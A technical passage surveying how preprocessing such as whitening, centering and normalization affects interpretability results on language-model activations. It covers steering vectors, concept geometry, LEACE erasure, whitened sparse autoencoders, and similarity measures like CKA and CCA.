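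Several later methods work with differences between codes. *Interpretable LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering* (2025) encodes the two sides of each prompt pair separately and looks for features that differ consistently. *SAE-SSV* (2025) starts from the difference between the average codes of positive and negative examples, keeps the most informative features, and then trains their strengths. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering image representations, includes a method that decodes the difference between average codes. These methods avoid both problems of direct decomposition, but they mainly produce new steering vectors, which may steer well without explaining how the original vector works.

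Hiramatsu and colleagues addressed the problem differently by training a new SAE on activation differences. They computed each difference by subtracting from a positive activation the most similar negative one in the same batch. They did not center the differences and left out the decoder's bias. Centering would have subtracted the average difference, which is the steering vector they wanted to explain. Feature strengths are still never negative, but a reduction in some behavior can have its own dictionary entry because the SAE learns from differences. In a vector for unsafe responses, they found components related to refusing requests, and removing those components changed the model's behavior in the intended way. This result is better evidence than a list of active features, although the dictionary applies only to the two datasets used to build it.

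## Whitening: giving every direction equal variance

Multiplying a whole dataset by one number leaves a dominant direction as dominant as before. Standardizing each coordinate does not always help either, because correlated coordinates can together produce a dominant direction. If two standardized coordinates have a correlation of 0.98, the variance is 1.98 along the diagonal where they rise together and 0.02 along the diagonal where one rises as the other falls. Whitening removes the correlation and gives both diagonals a variance of 1.

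### How whitening works

Whitening starts by subtracting the mean μ. The next step is to factor the covariance matrix as S = UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are the principal components and the diagonal matrix Λ holds the variance λᵢ along each one. Dividing an activation's value on each component by the standard deviation √λᵢ gives

z = Λ^(−1/2)Uᵀ(x − μ)

This is PCA whitening, and it leaves the data in principal-component coordinates. ZCA whitening multiplies by U once more, which rotates the result back to the original axes:

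z = UΛ^(−1/2)Uᵀ(x − μ)

Feucht explains that whitened data stays whitened after any rotation, so the covariance does not determine a unique whitening transform. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) notes that these rotations preserve inner products. PCA and ZCA whitening therefore give the same cosines and distances, and the choice between them matters only for methods that treat coordinates separately.

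In the two-coordinate example, whitening multiplies values along the first diagonal by 0.71 and values along the second by 7.1. If the small differences between the coordinates are mostly noise, the noise grows sevenfold. Researchers limit this amplification by adding a small constant ε and dividing by √(λᵢ + ε), which gives each component a variance of λᵢ/(λᵢ + ε). With ε = 0.01, components with variances of 100, 1 and 0.0001 end up with variances of 0.9999, 0.99 and 0.0099. The constant acts as a soft cutoff, so whitening equalizes directions with variance well above ε, while those far below it keep their relative sizes and stay small.

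### Treating variance as a nuisance

Whitening is a good idea if the variance along a direction is a poor indicator of its importance. One argument for this is a concern raised by Burns and colleagues that a network could shrink its activations along a direction and compensate in later layers without changing its behavior.

A dominant direction can also hide a poor fit in other directions. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) uses R², the share of variance explained, to measure how well a sum of one vector per concept reproduces an image's representation. In one of its two-dimensional examples, R² was high only because one direction dominated the variance, and whitening reduced R² to 0.509. The study therefore whitens before its main measurements.

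But a trained network's weights are fixed, so a direction that varies a thousandth as much as another has an equal effect on later layers only if their weights are a thousand times as sensitive to it. Variance may therefore be a rough guide to how much the network uses a direction, and whitening removes this information.

### Why whitening favors rare features

The variance that whitening equalizes includes the variance due to the feature under study, and that depends on how common the feature is. Suppose a share π of inputs has a feature, the two class means differ by δ, and both classes have the same internal covariance Σ. The squared separation of the classes, in units of the spread within them, is

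m = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

By the mixture formula, the total covariance is S = Σ + π(1 − π)δδᵀ. The Sherman–Morrison formula, which gives the inverse of a matrix after an update of this kind, yields

S⁻¹δ = Σ⁻¹δ / (1 + π(1 − π)m)

Multiplying by δᵀ gives the squared distance between the class means after whitening:

δᵀS⁻¹δ = m / (1 + π(1 − π)m)

For features that are equally clear before whitening, the table shows this distance at m = 100 and its limit as m grows.

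| Share of inputs with the feature | Squared distance for m = 100 | Limit for very large m |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.8 | 4 |
| 10% | 10 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 50 | 101 |
| 0.1% | 91 | 1,001 |

Whitening fixes the total variance along a feature's direction at 1. When the feature's two classes are equally common, a small gap between their means accounts for almost all of that variance, so the means can never be more than 2 units apart, however clear the feature is.

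Methods that use distances, such as clustering, will therefore give more weight to a feature found in 1% of the whitened data than to an equally clear one found in half of it. This may suit someone searching for rare dangerous behavior, but it also gives more weight to rare formatting quirks and makes the results depend on the mix of texts. If legal text made up half of one dataset and 1% of another, it would be about 3.6 times as far from everyday prose in the second, even with the same model and sentences.

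Whitening with Σ instead of S would preserve m, but estimating Σ requires labels for the classes.

### Whitening too few points

With few data points, whitening can erase every relation among them. Take n points in general position, meaning that none of them lies in the flat space through the others. This requires at least n − 1 dimensions. Put the centered points in the rows of a matrix X, with singular value decomposition X = PDQᵀ. Whitening within the n − 1 directions in which the points vary replaces the singular values in D with a constant, and gives Z = √n PQᵀ. The inner products between the whitened points are then

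ZZᵀ = nPPᵀ = nI − 11ᵀ

where 1 is a column of ones. The last step holds because the n − 1 columns of P span every direction except 1, which centering removed. Every point has squared length n − 1, and every pair has inner product −1, so all the cosines are

−1/(n − 1)

After whitening, the points form a regular simplex, the generalization of an equilateral triangle, whatever their original arrangement. Whitening therefore fixes the cosine between every pair, whereas centering alone fixes only the average cosine, and only for vectors of equal length. In the balanced version of the earlier example, the centered means of legal and medical text have a cosine of −0.80, and each has a cosine of −0.32 with everyday prose. Whitening these three means makes all three cosines −0.5.

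Real studies can easily fall into this range. If someone whitened the 171 emotion vectors from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with their own covariance, every pair would have a cosine of about −0.006, and joy would be exactly as far from sadness as from bliss. Whitening the 480 activations in *Temporal Preference Concepts*, which have 2,560 coordinates each, would also make them all equidistant. A nonzero ε reduces the effect, but there are still too few points to estimate the covariance in so many directions.

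More data prevent the exact simplex, but random pairs still become nearly orthogonal. If z and z′ are independent draws from whitened data in d dimensions, then

E[(zᵀz′)²] = E[zᵀz] = d

The typical inner product is therefore about √d and the typical squared length is d, so a typical cosine is around 1/√d. In 2,048 dimensions this is 0.02, whether or not the data have any meaningful structure.

### The causal inner product

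A dispute about how language models represent categories depends partly on these results. It began when Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, asked which inner product researchers should use to compare concepts. A language model turns a context x into a final activation λ(x) and has an output vector γ(y), the "unembedding", for each token y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y)). For any invertible matrix A, replacing γ with Aγ and λ with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ leaves every probability unchanged but can change the cosine between two concept vectors to almost anything. Training on these probabilities therefore does not determine the cosines.

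*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. Ordinary cosines are meaningful if only rotations count as harmless changes, but not if every invertible linear map does.

Park and colleagues added a requirement. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without the other, as language and gender do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". A causal inner product makes the vectors for such concepts orthogonal. To find one, they assumed that if someone picks a token uniformly from the vocabulary, its value on one concept is uncorrelated with its value on a separable one. This still left as many free parameters as there are dimensions. They had no principle for setting them and made the simplest choice, which gives

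⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′

This is the ordinary inner product after whitening the unembedding vectors.

The covariance here is computed over the token list, so "the" counts as much as the rarest token. Park and colleagues point out that separable concepts may well be correlated in natural text, so a covariance weighted by word frequency would not work. But the unweighted covariance still depends on which tokens are in the list, and a tokenizer with more French words or code fragments would give a different result.

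Whitening the unembeddings does not whiten the activations. To keep the probabilities the same, a researcher has to multiply the activations by Cov(γ)^(1/2), which stretches them along the directions where the unembeddings vary most.

In LLaMA-2 7B, Park and colleagues estimated vectors for 27 concepts by averaging differences between word pairs such as "king" and "queen". Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the new inner product. The exceptions were mostly between related concepts, such as two verb forms or two languages. These exceptions are better evidence that the geometry reflects meaning than the orthogonal pairs are, because random pairs of vectors would also be nearly orthogonal. Plain cosines may work reasonably well too. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that unrelated concepts tend to be almost orthogonal in ordinary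 Euclidean geometry and offers an explanation based on training.

Researchers still use both geometries. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) tries each, while *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the causal inner product.

### Do hierarchies have their own geometry?

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the approach to categories. They predicted that the vector for "animal" is orthogonal to the difference between "bird" and "animal", so that moving from "animal" to "bird" adds detail without changing how strongly the model represents "animal". They also predicted that the members of a category, such as mammal, bird and fish, form the corners of a simplex. They reported support for both predictions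 in Google's Gemma model, using 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy.

A LessWrong post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense*, applied the same code to a set of emotion words and a set of five meaningless categories, each containing about 100 unrelated words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". Both sets showed the same orthogonality, and the meaningless categories also formed a simplex. The post attributes the orthogonality to high dimension, since random vectors in high-dimensional spaces are nearly orthogonal. A commenter suspected that whitening itself made most of the results trivial.

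The objection to the simplices is sound. Any five vectors in general position are the corners of some simplex, so finding one is no evidence about categories. In a comment on the post, Kiho Park replied that the contribution was to define concept vectors with a length as well as a direction. He added that the theory predicts tokens concentrated at the corners, but in practice they were somewhat dispersed.

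He agreed that the original orthogonality experiments lacked baselines and described three new ones. Pairing each concept with a random parent did not produce orthogonality, which he took as evidence that high dimension isn't the whole explanation. Shuffling the unembeddings among the words did produce it. Shuffling makes each category a random set of words, but the words of "bird" still all belong to "animal". Finally, when the researchers estimated child and parent from separate words, orthogonality disappeared in the shuffled data but persisted in the real data.

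Simple averages show why overlap matters. Suppose all words have orthogonal vectors of squared length L, a parent category contains p words, and a child category contains c of them. If M is the parent's average and C the child's, then

C · M = cL/(cp) = L/p

M · M = pL/p² = L/p

so M · (C − M) = 0. The predicted orthogonality appears even though the words have nothing in common. If the child's words are not among the parent's, C · M is 0 and the cosine between M and C − M is −1/√(1 + p/c), or −0.45 for a parent with 40 words and a child with 10. This accounts for the random parents as well as the shuffled data.

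If every word has a shared "animal" component of squared length L/2 in addition to its own part, the cosine is only −0.10 with separate words for parent and child. The split-data test can therefore distinguish real categories from random ones, and it is the best evidence for the hierarchy claim. But it mainly shows that words in a category share a component, which doesn't establish a special mechanism for hierarchies.

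Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer a simpler explanation for that structure. They found that words closer together in WordNet appear near each other in text more often, and that this effect falls off roughly exponentially with distance in the hierarchy. They proved that the leading components of word vectors built from such statistics separate broad branches first, such as plants from animals, and finer ones later, such as birds from fish. The same pattern appeared in Gemma 2B's unembeddings and in word2vec, a much simpler word-embedding method. They conclude that the hierarchical geometry is real but need not come from exactly orthogonal concept directions.

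Their account relies on differences in variance that whitening can erase. In a tree of seven words from "organism" down to "bird" and "fish", their fitted decay rate gives the plant–animal split about 1.5 times the variance of the bird–fish split. Whitening those seven vectors with their own covariance would equalize the two variances and turn the tree into a regular simplex. Whitening with the whole vocabulary's covariance, as Park and colleagues did, does not necessarily equalize the variances completely.

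The disagreement over emotions is partly about what orthogonality should mean. The post's author objects that joy and sadness should point in opposite directions, and that otherwise it would be impossible to steer both ways along one vector. Park replied that the plot in question was not based on estimates of both concepts. The post's author also describes a separate exchange in which the researchers argued that some contexts make both "joy" and "sad" more likely, so the two are causally separable and need not be opposed.

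### Reading a feature and writing it

The covariance also determines how the best direction for detecting a feature differs from the best one for changing it. Suppose that s is 1 for French text and 0 for English, d is how formal the text is, and an activation is

x = (s + d, d)

An activation's dot product with (1, −1) is exactly s, because (s + d) − d = s. The second coordinate contains no information about language, but it gets a negative weight to cancel formality. Adding (1, −1) to an activation, however, would raise s by 2 and lower d by 1. Adding (1, 0) would raise s by 1 and leave d unchanged. In 2014, Haufe and colleagues made this distinction between recovering a signal and changing it for brain imaging, and warned against interpreting a classifier's weights as a map of where a signal is.

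If language and formality are uncorrelated, the difference between the French and English means, δ, is the writing direction, (1, 0). The reading direction is S⁻¹δ, up to a scale factor, where S is the covariance matrix. Multiplying by S⁻¹ reduces the weight on directions that vary for other reasons.

As Feucht recounts, Marks and Tegmark's mass-mean probing takes the difference between class means, δ, as a concept's direction, instead of using the boundary that logistic regression finds. Its inverse-covariance version scores an activation by δᵀS⁻¹(x − μ). This is the classical linear discriminant, which is optimal if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance and the threshold reflects how common each class is.

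Changing the share of French text changes only this probe's scale and threshold, because S⁻¹δ and Σ⁻¹δ point in the same direction for every π, by the Sherman–Morrison result. The other features in the data matter more. If every training text is equally formal, the probe can't learn from the covariance to cancel formality, and it may fail on texts that vary in it. If the French texts are more formal on average, δ becomes (1 + c, c) for some positive c, and steering with δ adds formality along with French.

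When there are fewer activations than coordinates, S has no inverse, and the usual remedy is to replace it with S + εI. Increasing ε turns (S + εI)⁻¹δ toward δ, which moves the probe from the reading direction toward the writing direction.

Park and colleagues also distinguish reading from writing, but they convert between the two with the covariance of the unembedding vectors, Cov(γ). They read a concept from activations with its unembedding vector γ̄ and write it by adding Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄. In LLaMA-2, after the words "Long live the", adding the male-to-female vector made "queen" the most likely next word and eventually pushed "king" out of the top five. In a related test, the same vector raised "queen" relative to "king" without affecting the choice between "King" and "king". The French example instead converts from reading to writing by multiplying by the covariance of the activations. The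 two conversions agree for every concept only if that covariance is proportional to Cov(γ)⁻¹, which training does not guarantee.

### Erasing a concept with the least change

LEACE, a 2023 method by Belrose and colleagues, removes a concept from activations so that a linear classifier can no longer detect it. According to Feucht, it applies ZCA whitening, projects out the direction that covaries with the labels, and then undoes the whitening, which moves the points as little as possible. For a concept with two values, these steps reduce to

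x′ = x − δ · δᵀS⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀS⁻¹δ)

The fraction reads how much of the concept an activation contains, using S⁻¹δ, and the method subtracts that amount along δ.

In the French example, the formula subtracts s from the first coordinate, apart from a constant, and leaves (d, d), which removes language and keeps formality intact. Projecting out the writing direction (1, 0) without whitening also removes language, but it deletes the whole first coordinate. If s and d had equal variance, this would double the mean squared distance that the activations move. Projecting out the reading direction (1, −1) doesn't remove language, because the result, (d + s/2, d + s/2), still depends on s.

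The scale factor that depends on class balance appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. If only the balance changes, the same matrix still erases the concept, and μ affects only a constant shift. A confound, however, does change the result. If French texts are more formal in the data, LEACE also removes the part of formality that language predicts, because otherwise a classifier could use formality to guess the language. If the model then writes less formally without "French", that finding reflects the dataset as well as the model.

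### Whitened sparse autoencoders

Whitening is a standard step in classical sparse coding. Sarawatula and Klindt (2026), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, tested it on language models by training TopK SAEs and ReLU SAEs (which use an L1 penalty) on a middle layer of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They trained each configuration twice, once on ordinary activations and once on whitened ones. In the whitened runs, they converted the SAE's output back to the original units before computing the reconstruction loss.

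The table gives their average scores. The sparse probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single dictionary entry. The other two interpretability scores measure disentanglement, or how selectively switching off entries removes a concept. One is for removing a misleading correlation, such as the one between gender and profession, and the other is for removing one class while leaving the rest intact.

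| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Sparse probing | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removing a misleading correlation | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Removing one class | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Explained variance fell by about 5% and sparse probing improved by about 7% in both kinds of SAE. The two disentanglement scores rose by 54% and 372% in the ReLU SAEs, but neither changed significantly in the TopK SAEs. The 372% increase is so large mostly because that score started very low, and the whitened ReLU SAEs still scored below the unwhitened TopK SAEs on both tests.

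The ReLU comparison also did not hold sparsity constant. Sarawatula and Klindt used the same penalty coefficients with and without whitening and computed the penalty in the whitened space, where entry strengths have different units. The same coefficient can then produce a different number of active entries, which the study does not report. The disentanglement gains could therefore come from a change in sparsity. The TopK SAEs had the same limit of 80 or 160 active entries in both conditions, so their gain in sparse probing is much stronger evidence for whitening.

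Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that reconstruction got worse because whitening gives equal importance to all directions, including noisy ones. The loss cannot cause this, because it is computed in the original units and so still weights errors by variance. The effect more likely comes from how the SAE chooses its active entries. If dictionary entries have length 1 in the whitened space, a TopK SAE ranks them by their strength in that space. It can then choose an entry that describes a low-variance direction over one that would reduce the loss more.

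Their theoretical case for whitening comes from a two-dimensional simulation with two sparse sources. If a matrix A mixes independent sources with unit variance, the mixture has covariance AAᵀ. Whitening then turns A into a rotation, which makes the true directions orthogonal and much easier to find. The argument does not directly apply to a dictionary with 16,384 entries for 768 dimensions, because the entries cannot all be orthogonal.

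They estimated the covariance from only 20,480 tokens for Pythia and 32,768 for Gemma, whose activations have 2,304 coordinates at that layer. Even if Gemma's activations had equal variance in every direction and the tokens were independent, the estimated variances would range from about 0.54 to 1.6 times the true variance, according to random-matrix theory. Whitening would then stretch some directions and shrink others by chance alone.

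Delisle and Tan compared whitening with PC1 removal, allowing 64 coefficients per token in each case. In Qwen-2.5-7B, whitening reduced the error outside PC1 (the content error) by 39.4%, and removing PC1 reduced it by 37.6%. When they inserted the reconstructions into the model, its loss was 2.465 with either method and 2.505 with a standard SAE. But whitening raised the total error to 2.4 times the standard SAE's, while removing PC1 lowered it.

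The two methods performed so similarly because of the value of ε. Delisle and Tan set it to one ten-thousandth of the variance along PC1. PC1 dominates Qwen's variance so much that the other 3,583 directions have an average variance of about 1/320 of ε. Whitening therefore gave PC1 a variance close to 1 and left a typical other direction at about 0.003. It mostly shrank PC1 and largely preserved the relative sizes of the small directions.

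Shrinking PC1 also accounts for the higher total error. Undoing the whitening enlarges errors along PC1 that were small in the whitened space. Judging from the reported scores, about three quarters of the whitened SAE's total error lay along PC1, compared with almost none of a standard SAE's. Removing PC1 avoids this problem because the exact component is added back afterward.

In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B, whitening changed the content error by less than 2%. The Qwen result is therefore good evidence for shrinking an extreme PC1, but weak evidence about equalizing the remaining directions, because whitening with this ε barely equalized them.

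## Preprocessing in measures of similarity between representations

Whitening removes differences in variance between directions. Some measures of similarity between representations also remove these differences, while others keep them, and some center the data. Applying a preprocessing step before computing a measure matters only if the step changes the score, in which case two researchers who preprocess the same activations differently can reach different conclusions.

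### Transformations that leave a score unchanged

Cosine similarity compares two activations u and v by the angle between them, u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two representations of the same inputs, such as two models' activations for the same sentences. The researcher measures the distance between every pair of inputs within each representation, often as 1 minus the cosine similarity, and then correlates the two sets of distances. A rank correlation uses only the order of the distances.

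Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds one direction in each of two representations so that the inputs' positions along them correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of directions, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. A common similarity score is the average squared correlation over all pairs.

For centered kernel alignment (CKA), put the activations for n inputs in the rows of X and Y, so that K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ contain the dot products between inputs. The centering matrix is H = I − 11ᵀ/n, where 1 is a column of ones, and multiplying X by H subtracts the mean activation from every row. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed the following score for comparing neural networks:

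CKA = tr(KHLH) / √(tr(KHKH) · tr(LHLH))

The table shows what happens to each score when someone transforms all the activations in a representation.

| Measure | Add one vector to all | Rotate | Multiply all by one positive number | Rescale each activation separately | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Changes | Same | Same | Same | Changes |
| RSA with cosine distances | Changes | Same | Same | Same | Changes |
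| CCA | Same | Same | Same | Changes | Same |
| CKA | Same | Same | Same | Changes | Changes |

Subtracting a mean affects cosine similarity and RSA but not CCA or CKA, which already center the data. Unit normalization affects CCA and CKA but not cosine similarity or RSA.

Kornblith and colleagues point out that a similarity score unchanged by both rotations and coordinate rescaling must be unchanged by every invertible linear map, because any such map consists of a rotation, a separate rescaling of each coordinate, and another rotation. *MIRCID* (2026), a study of drug mechanisms, standardizes its representations before computing CKA. This makes the units of each coordinate irrelevant, but the score then depends on the choice of axes.

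### Why CCA needs many inputs

Kornblith and colleagues proved that a similarity measure unaffected by invertible linear maps cannot distinguish between representations with at least as many dimensions as inputs. If X and Y both have n rows and rank n, there is an invertible matrix A such that XA = Y, so the measure must give X and Y the same score when comparing them with any third representation. For the same reason, whitening a small set of points turns it into a regular simplex.

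Real studies can reach this limit. Holmström and colleagues compared languages using 1,012 parallel sentences, and 20 of their 21 models have at least 1,024 coordinates per activation. CCA would have found a perfect correlation between every pair of languages in those 20 models, unless some sentences' activations were linearly dependent.

More data would solve this problem, but Kornblith and colleagues also object to CCA's invariance to invertible linear maps. Networks trained from different random starting weights develop similar large principal components, so variance contains information that CCA discards. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adds that batch normalization, a common step inside networks, applies an invertible linear map and changes how the network behaves, so it is unclear why a similarity measure should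 ignore such maps.

The two measures are closely related. Let λᵢ and λ′ⱼ be the variances along the principal components of X and Y, and let ρᵢⱼ be the correlation between the inputs' positions on component i of X and component j of Y. Then

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢλ′ⱼρᵢⱼ² / √(Σᵢλᵢ² · Σⱼλ′ⱼ²)

If both representations have the same number of dimensions, whitening them makes every variance equal, and linear CKA becomes the average squared correlation from CCA. Without whitening, high-variance components dominate the score. Suppose PC1 has 90% of the variance in both representations, with the rest spread evenly over 100 other directions. If the representations agree perfectly on PC1 and on nothing else, CKA is still about 0.9999.

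SVCCA is a compromise that keeps enough principal components to explain a fixed share of the variance, then applies CCA to them. The choice of share can matter a great deal, since a 98% threshold would keep only two directions at the layer of Qwen3-8B described earlier.

### Why CKA subtracts the mean

The centering in CKA comes from research on kernels, functions that measure the similarity of two inputs. In *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012) wanted a score to predict how well a kernel classifies data. An earlier score compared the kernel with the labels but centered neither.

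They showed the problem with a simple example. A share α of the points lies at (−1, 0) with the label −1, and the rest lies at (1, 0) with the label +1. The kernel is x · x′ + 1, where the added 1 has the same effect as a common offset. This kernel separates the classes perfectly, but the uncentered score is

√(α² + (1 − α)²)

The uncentered score is 0.71 for an even split and 0.91 for a nine-to-one split, so it depends on class balance even though the classes are equally easy to separate. The centered score is 1 in both cases.

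On all five real datasets tested, the centered score correlated better with the accuracy of different kernels than the uncentered score did. For DNA splice sites, the correlation was 0.95 with centering and −0.45 without. On the other four datasets, centering raised the correlation by at most 0.10.

Cortes and colleagues also distinguish between centering activations and centering similarity scores. Subtracting the average similarity from every entry of K does not generally remove a common offset in the activations. The same distinction matters in RSA, where a Pearson correlation subtracts the average distance from each set of distances, but those distances still depend on any offset in the activations.

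Linearly rescaling a set of distances does not correct for anisotropy when the distances are compared by correlation, because it changes neither Pearson nor rank correlations. Jeong (2026) explains this in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, which compares the arrangement of 21 emotion vectors in twelve small models. Correlations between five of the model families were 0.74–0.92, but Gemma-3 1B's base model, with an anisotropy of 0.997, had a correlation of about 0.20 with every other model. Jeong treats this low figure as unreliable, but with only one such model, we can't tell whether anisotropy distorted the comparison or the model's emotion vectors really are arranged differently.

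The extraction method mattered more than the choice of model. Jeong compared two sets of emotion vectors from the same model, whose extraction differed in eight settings, and found a correlation of only 0.02–0.03. The settings included prompt count, layer and token position as well as centering and normalization, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of centering and normalization.

The study also chose the layer in each model with the lowest average cosine between centered emotion vectors. For 21 vectors of equal length, centering alone fixes that average at −0.05, so the criterion mostly reflects how much the vectors' lengths differ.

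### Coordinates that still dominate after centering

A common offset can come from a few coordinates. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) split cosine similarity into one term per coordinate, uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), and averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In two layers of XLNet, a language model from 2019, one of the 768 coordinates contributed at least 99% of the average cosine. In the last layer, the top coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others had an average near zero and a standard deviation of 0.77.

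A large constant coordinate would raise every cosine without affecting which pairs are most similar. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore also tested whether a few coordinates accounted for the differences in cosine between pairs. They removed the top coordinates, recomputed the cosines, and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the new ones explained.

| Model and layer | One coordinate removed | Three coordinates removed |
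|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, last layer | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 5% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, last layer | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, last layer | 3% | 2% |
| Word2vec | 99.8% | 99.3% |

In the four transformers, comparing two tokens mostly meant comparing one to three coordinates. When Timkey and van Schijndel set those coordinates to zero, the effect on the models' predictions was not correspondingly large. The coordinates correlated strongly with a token's position and with punctuation.

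Centering removes a coordinate's mean but not its variance. Suppose one coordinate has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and 400 others have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The large coordinate accounts for 96% of an activation's average squared length before centering and 50% afterward. Centering brings the average cosine to zero, so the data no longer look anisotropic. But the cosine between a typical pair of activations is still around 0.5 or −0.5, depending on whether the two tokens are on the same side of the large coordinate's mean. The other 400 coordinates together typically change it by only 0.025.

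Standardization gives the large coordinate the same weight as each of the other 400. Timkey and van Schijndel found that standardizing made cosine similarity match human judgments of word similarity more closely. This is better evidence for standardization than a lower average cosine, which centering alone would produce.

### Moving a subset of the inputs

A few unusual inputs can have a similar effect on CKA. In 2022, Davari and colleagues reported that moving a subset of the points can change the score substantially. To see why, suppose a representation of many inputs has variance 1 in each of d directions. Move a share π of the inputs by a distance t along a direction that the representation did not use before, choosing those inputs independently of their original positions. By the mixture formula, the new direction has variance π(1 − π)t². Because CKA squares the variances, the effect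 depends on

q = π²(1 − π)²t⁴ / d

If two representations are identical, moving the inputs in only one of them lowers CKA from 1 to 1/√(1 + q). If they are unrelated, moving the same inputs in both raises CKA from about 0 to q/(1 + q).

With 100 directions, a typical activation has length 10. Moving the activations for 1% of the inputs by ten times that length gives q = 98. CKA then falls to 0.10 for the identical representations and rises to 0.99 for the unrelated ones. In either case, a linear classifier could give the new direction zero weight, so everything that was linearly readable before remains so.

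If two language models both have massive activations at the first token of every input, a CKA computed over all tokens may be close to 1 because of those tokens alone. Recomputing it without them can show whether the models' representations are similar on the remaining tokens.

The formula also shows that the score depends on the mix of inputs. Suppose two otherwise unrelated representations both separate legal text from everyday prose by a distance of 10. CKA is 0.86 if 50% of the inputs are legal texts, 0.45 if 10% are, and 0.01 if 1% are.

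### Small-sample bias

CKA can also be high for unrelated representations because there are too few inputs. The numerator includes each input's dot product with itself in both representations. These products are positive even if the representations have nothing in common. For two independent sets of random activations with p coordinates of equal variance, CKA is approximately

p / (n + p)

With 4,096 coordinates, the bias is 0.80 for 1,012 inputs and 0.04 for 100,000. If the variances are unequal, the effective number of dimensions, r = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², replaces the number of coordinates, p, so the bias is small when one component has most of the variance.

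*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) attributes the usual correction to Song and colleagues (2012). It sets the diagonals of K and L to zero, which gives K₀ and L₀, and replaces tr(KHLH) with

h(K, L) = [tr(K₀L₀) + (1ᵀK₀1)(1ᵀL₀1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 · 1ᵀK₀L₀1 / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

The last two terms in the brackets do the centering without reusing any input. Debiased CKA is h(K, L) / √(h(K, K) h(L, L)), which can be negative. It is still biased if a study records only a sample of neurons, because the denominator compares each sample of neurons with itself. This matters more for brain recordings than for language models, where researchers can read every coordinate.

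*The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) shows how misleading the uncorrected score can be. Adding random noise to the activations, or shuffling which inputs were paired, raised ordinary CKA but not debiased CKA. The effect of noise follows from the formula, since noise spreads variance over more directions and so raises r.

A similarity score can be stable across samples and still be biased. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that most versions of CKA stabilized with ten images from each of 1,000 categories, and that CKA with an ordinary dot product varied little between random subsets of 10,000 images. But all subsets of that size have about the same bias, which would be 0.09 for unrelated representations with 1,000 effective dimensions. A version of CKA that emphasizes short distances needed 30,000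 images to stabilize and still varied slightly more.

### Four measures of what languages share

If a model represents languages similarly, what it learns in English should transfer to the others. Holmström and colleagues tested how well four similarity measures predict this transfer. They fine-tuned 21 base models on English examples of five tasks, such as reading comprehension, and tested them on up to nine other languages.

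They computed two of the measures, CKA and average neuron correlation (ANC), from average activations for parallel sentences. ANC correlates each coordinate's values in one language with the same coordinate's values in another, then averages the absolute correlations.

The other two measures use individual tokens. Interlingual local overlap (ILO) finds each token's five nearest neighbors by cosine similarity and scores how often they come from other languages. Gaussian dominance keeps the principal components that explain 98% of the variance and fits one normal distribution to each language. Its score is the share of tokens that fit another language's distribution better than their own.

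| Measure | Correlation with transfer | Controlling for model size | Tasks with a significant correlation | Significant within model families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | Yes |
| ANC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | No |
| Gaussian dominance | 0.52 | 0.50 | 2 of 5 | No |
| CKA | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0 of 5 | No |

This is good evidence that the choice of measure can determine the conclusion, but weaker evidence that ILO is the best measure. The 21 models come from only five families, and ILO's correlation drops to 0.78 without the OPT models, which were trained mostly on English.

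Gaussian dominance fails because of its preprocessing. It gives XGLM-4.5B and OPT-6.7B the same score, 0.03, even though XGLM transfers much better (0.55 versus 0.41). In other models, the 98% threshold leaves only two components. As noted earlier, probes could not identify the language from those components but reached 96–99% accuracy on the directions PCA discarded. If ten languages are indistinguishable in the remaining plane, a token fits its own language best only a tenth of the time, so the score should be about 0.9. The seemingly good scores of Qwen3-8B (0.90) and SmolLM3-3B (0.89) are therefore what we would expect if PCA had removed the differences between languages.

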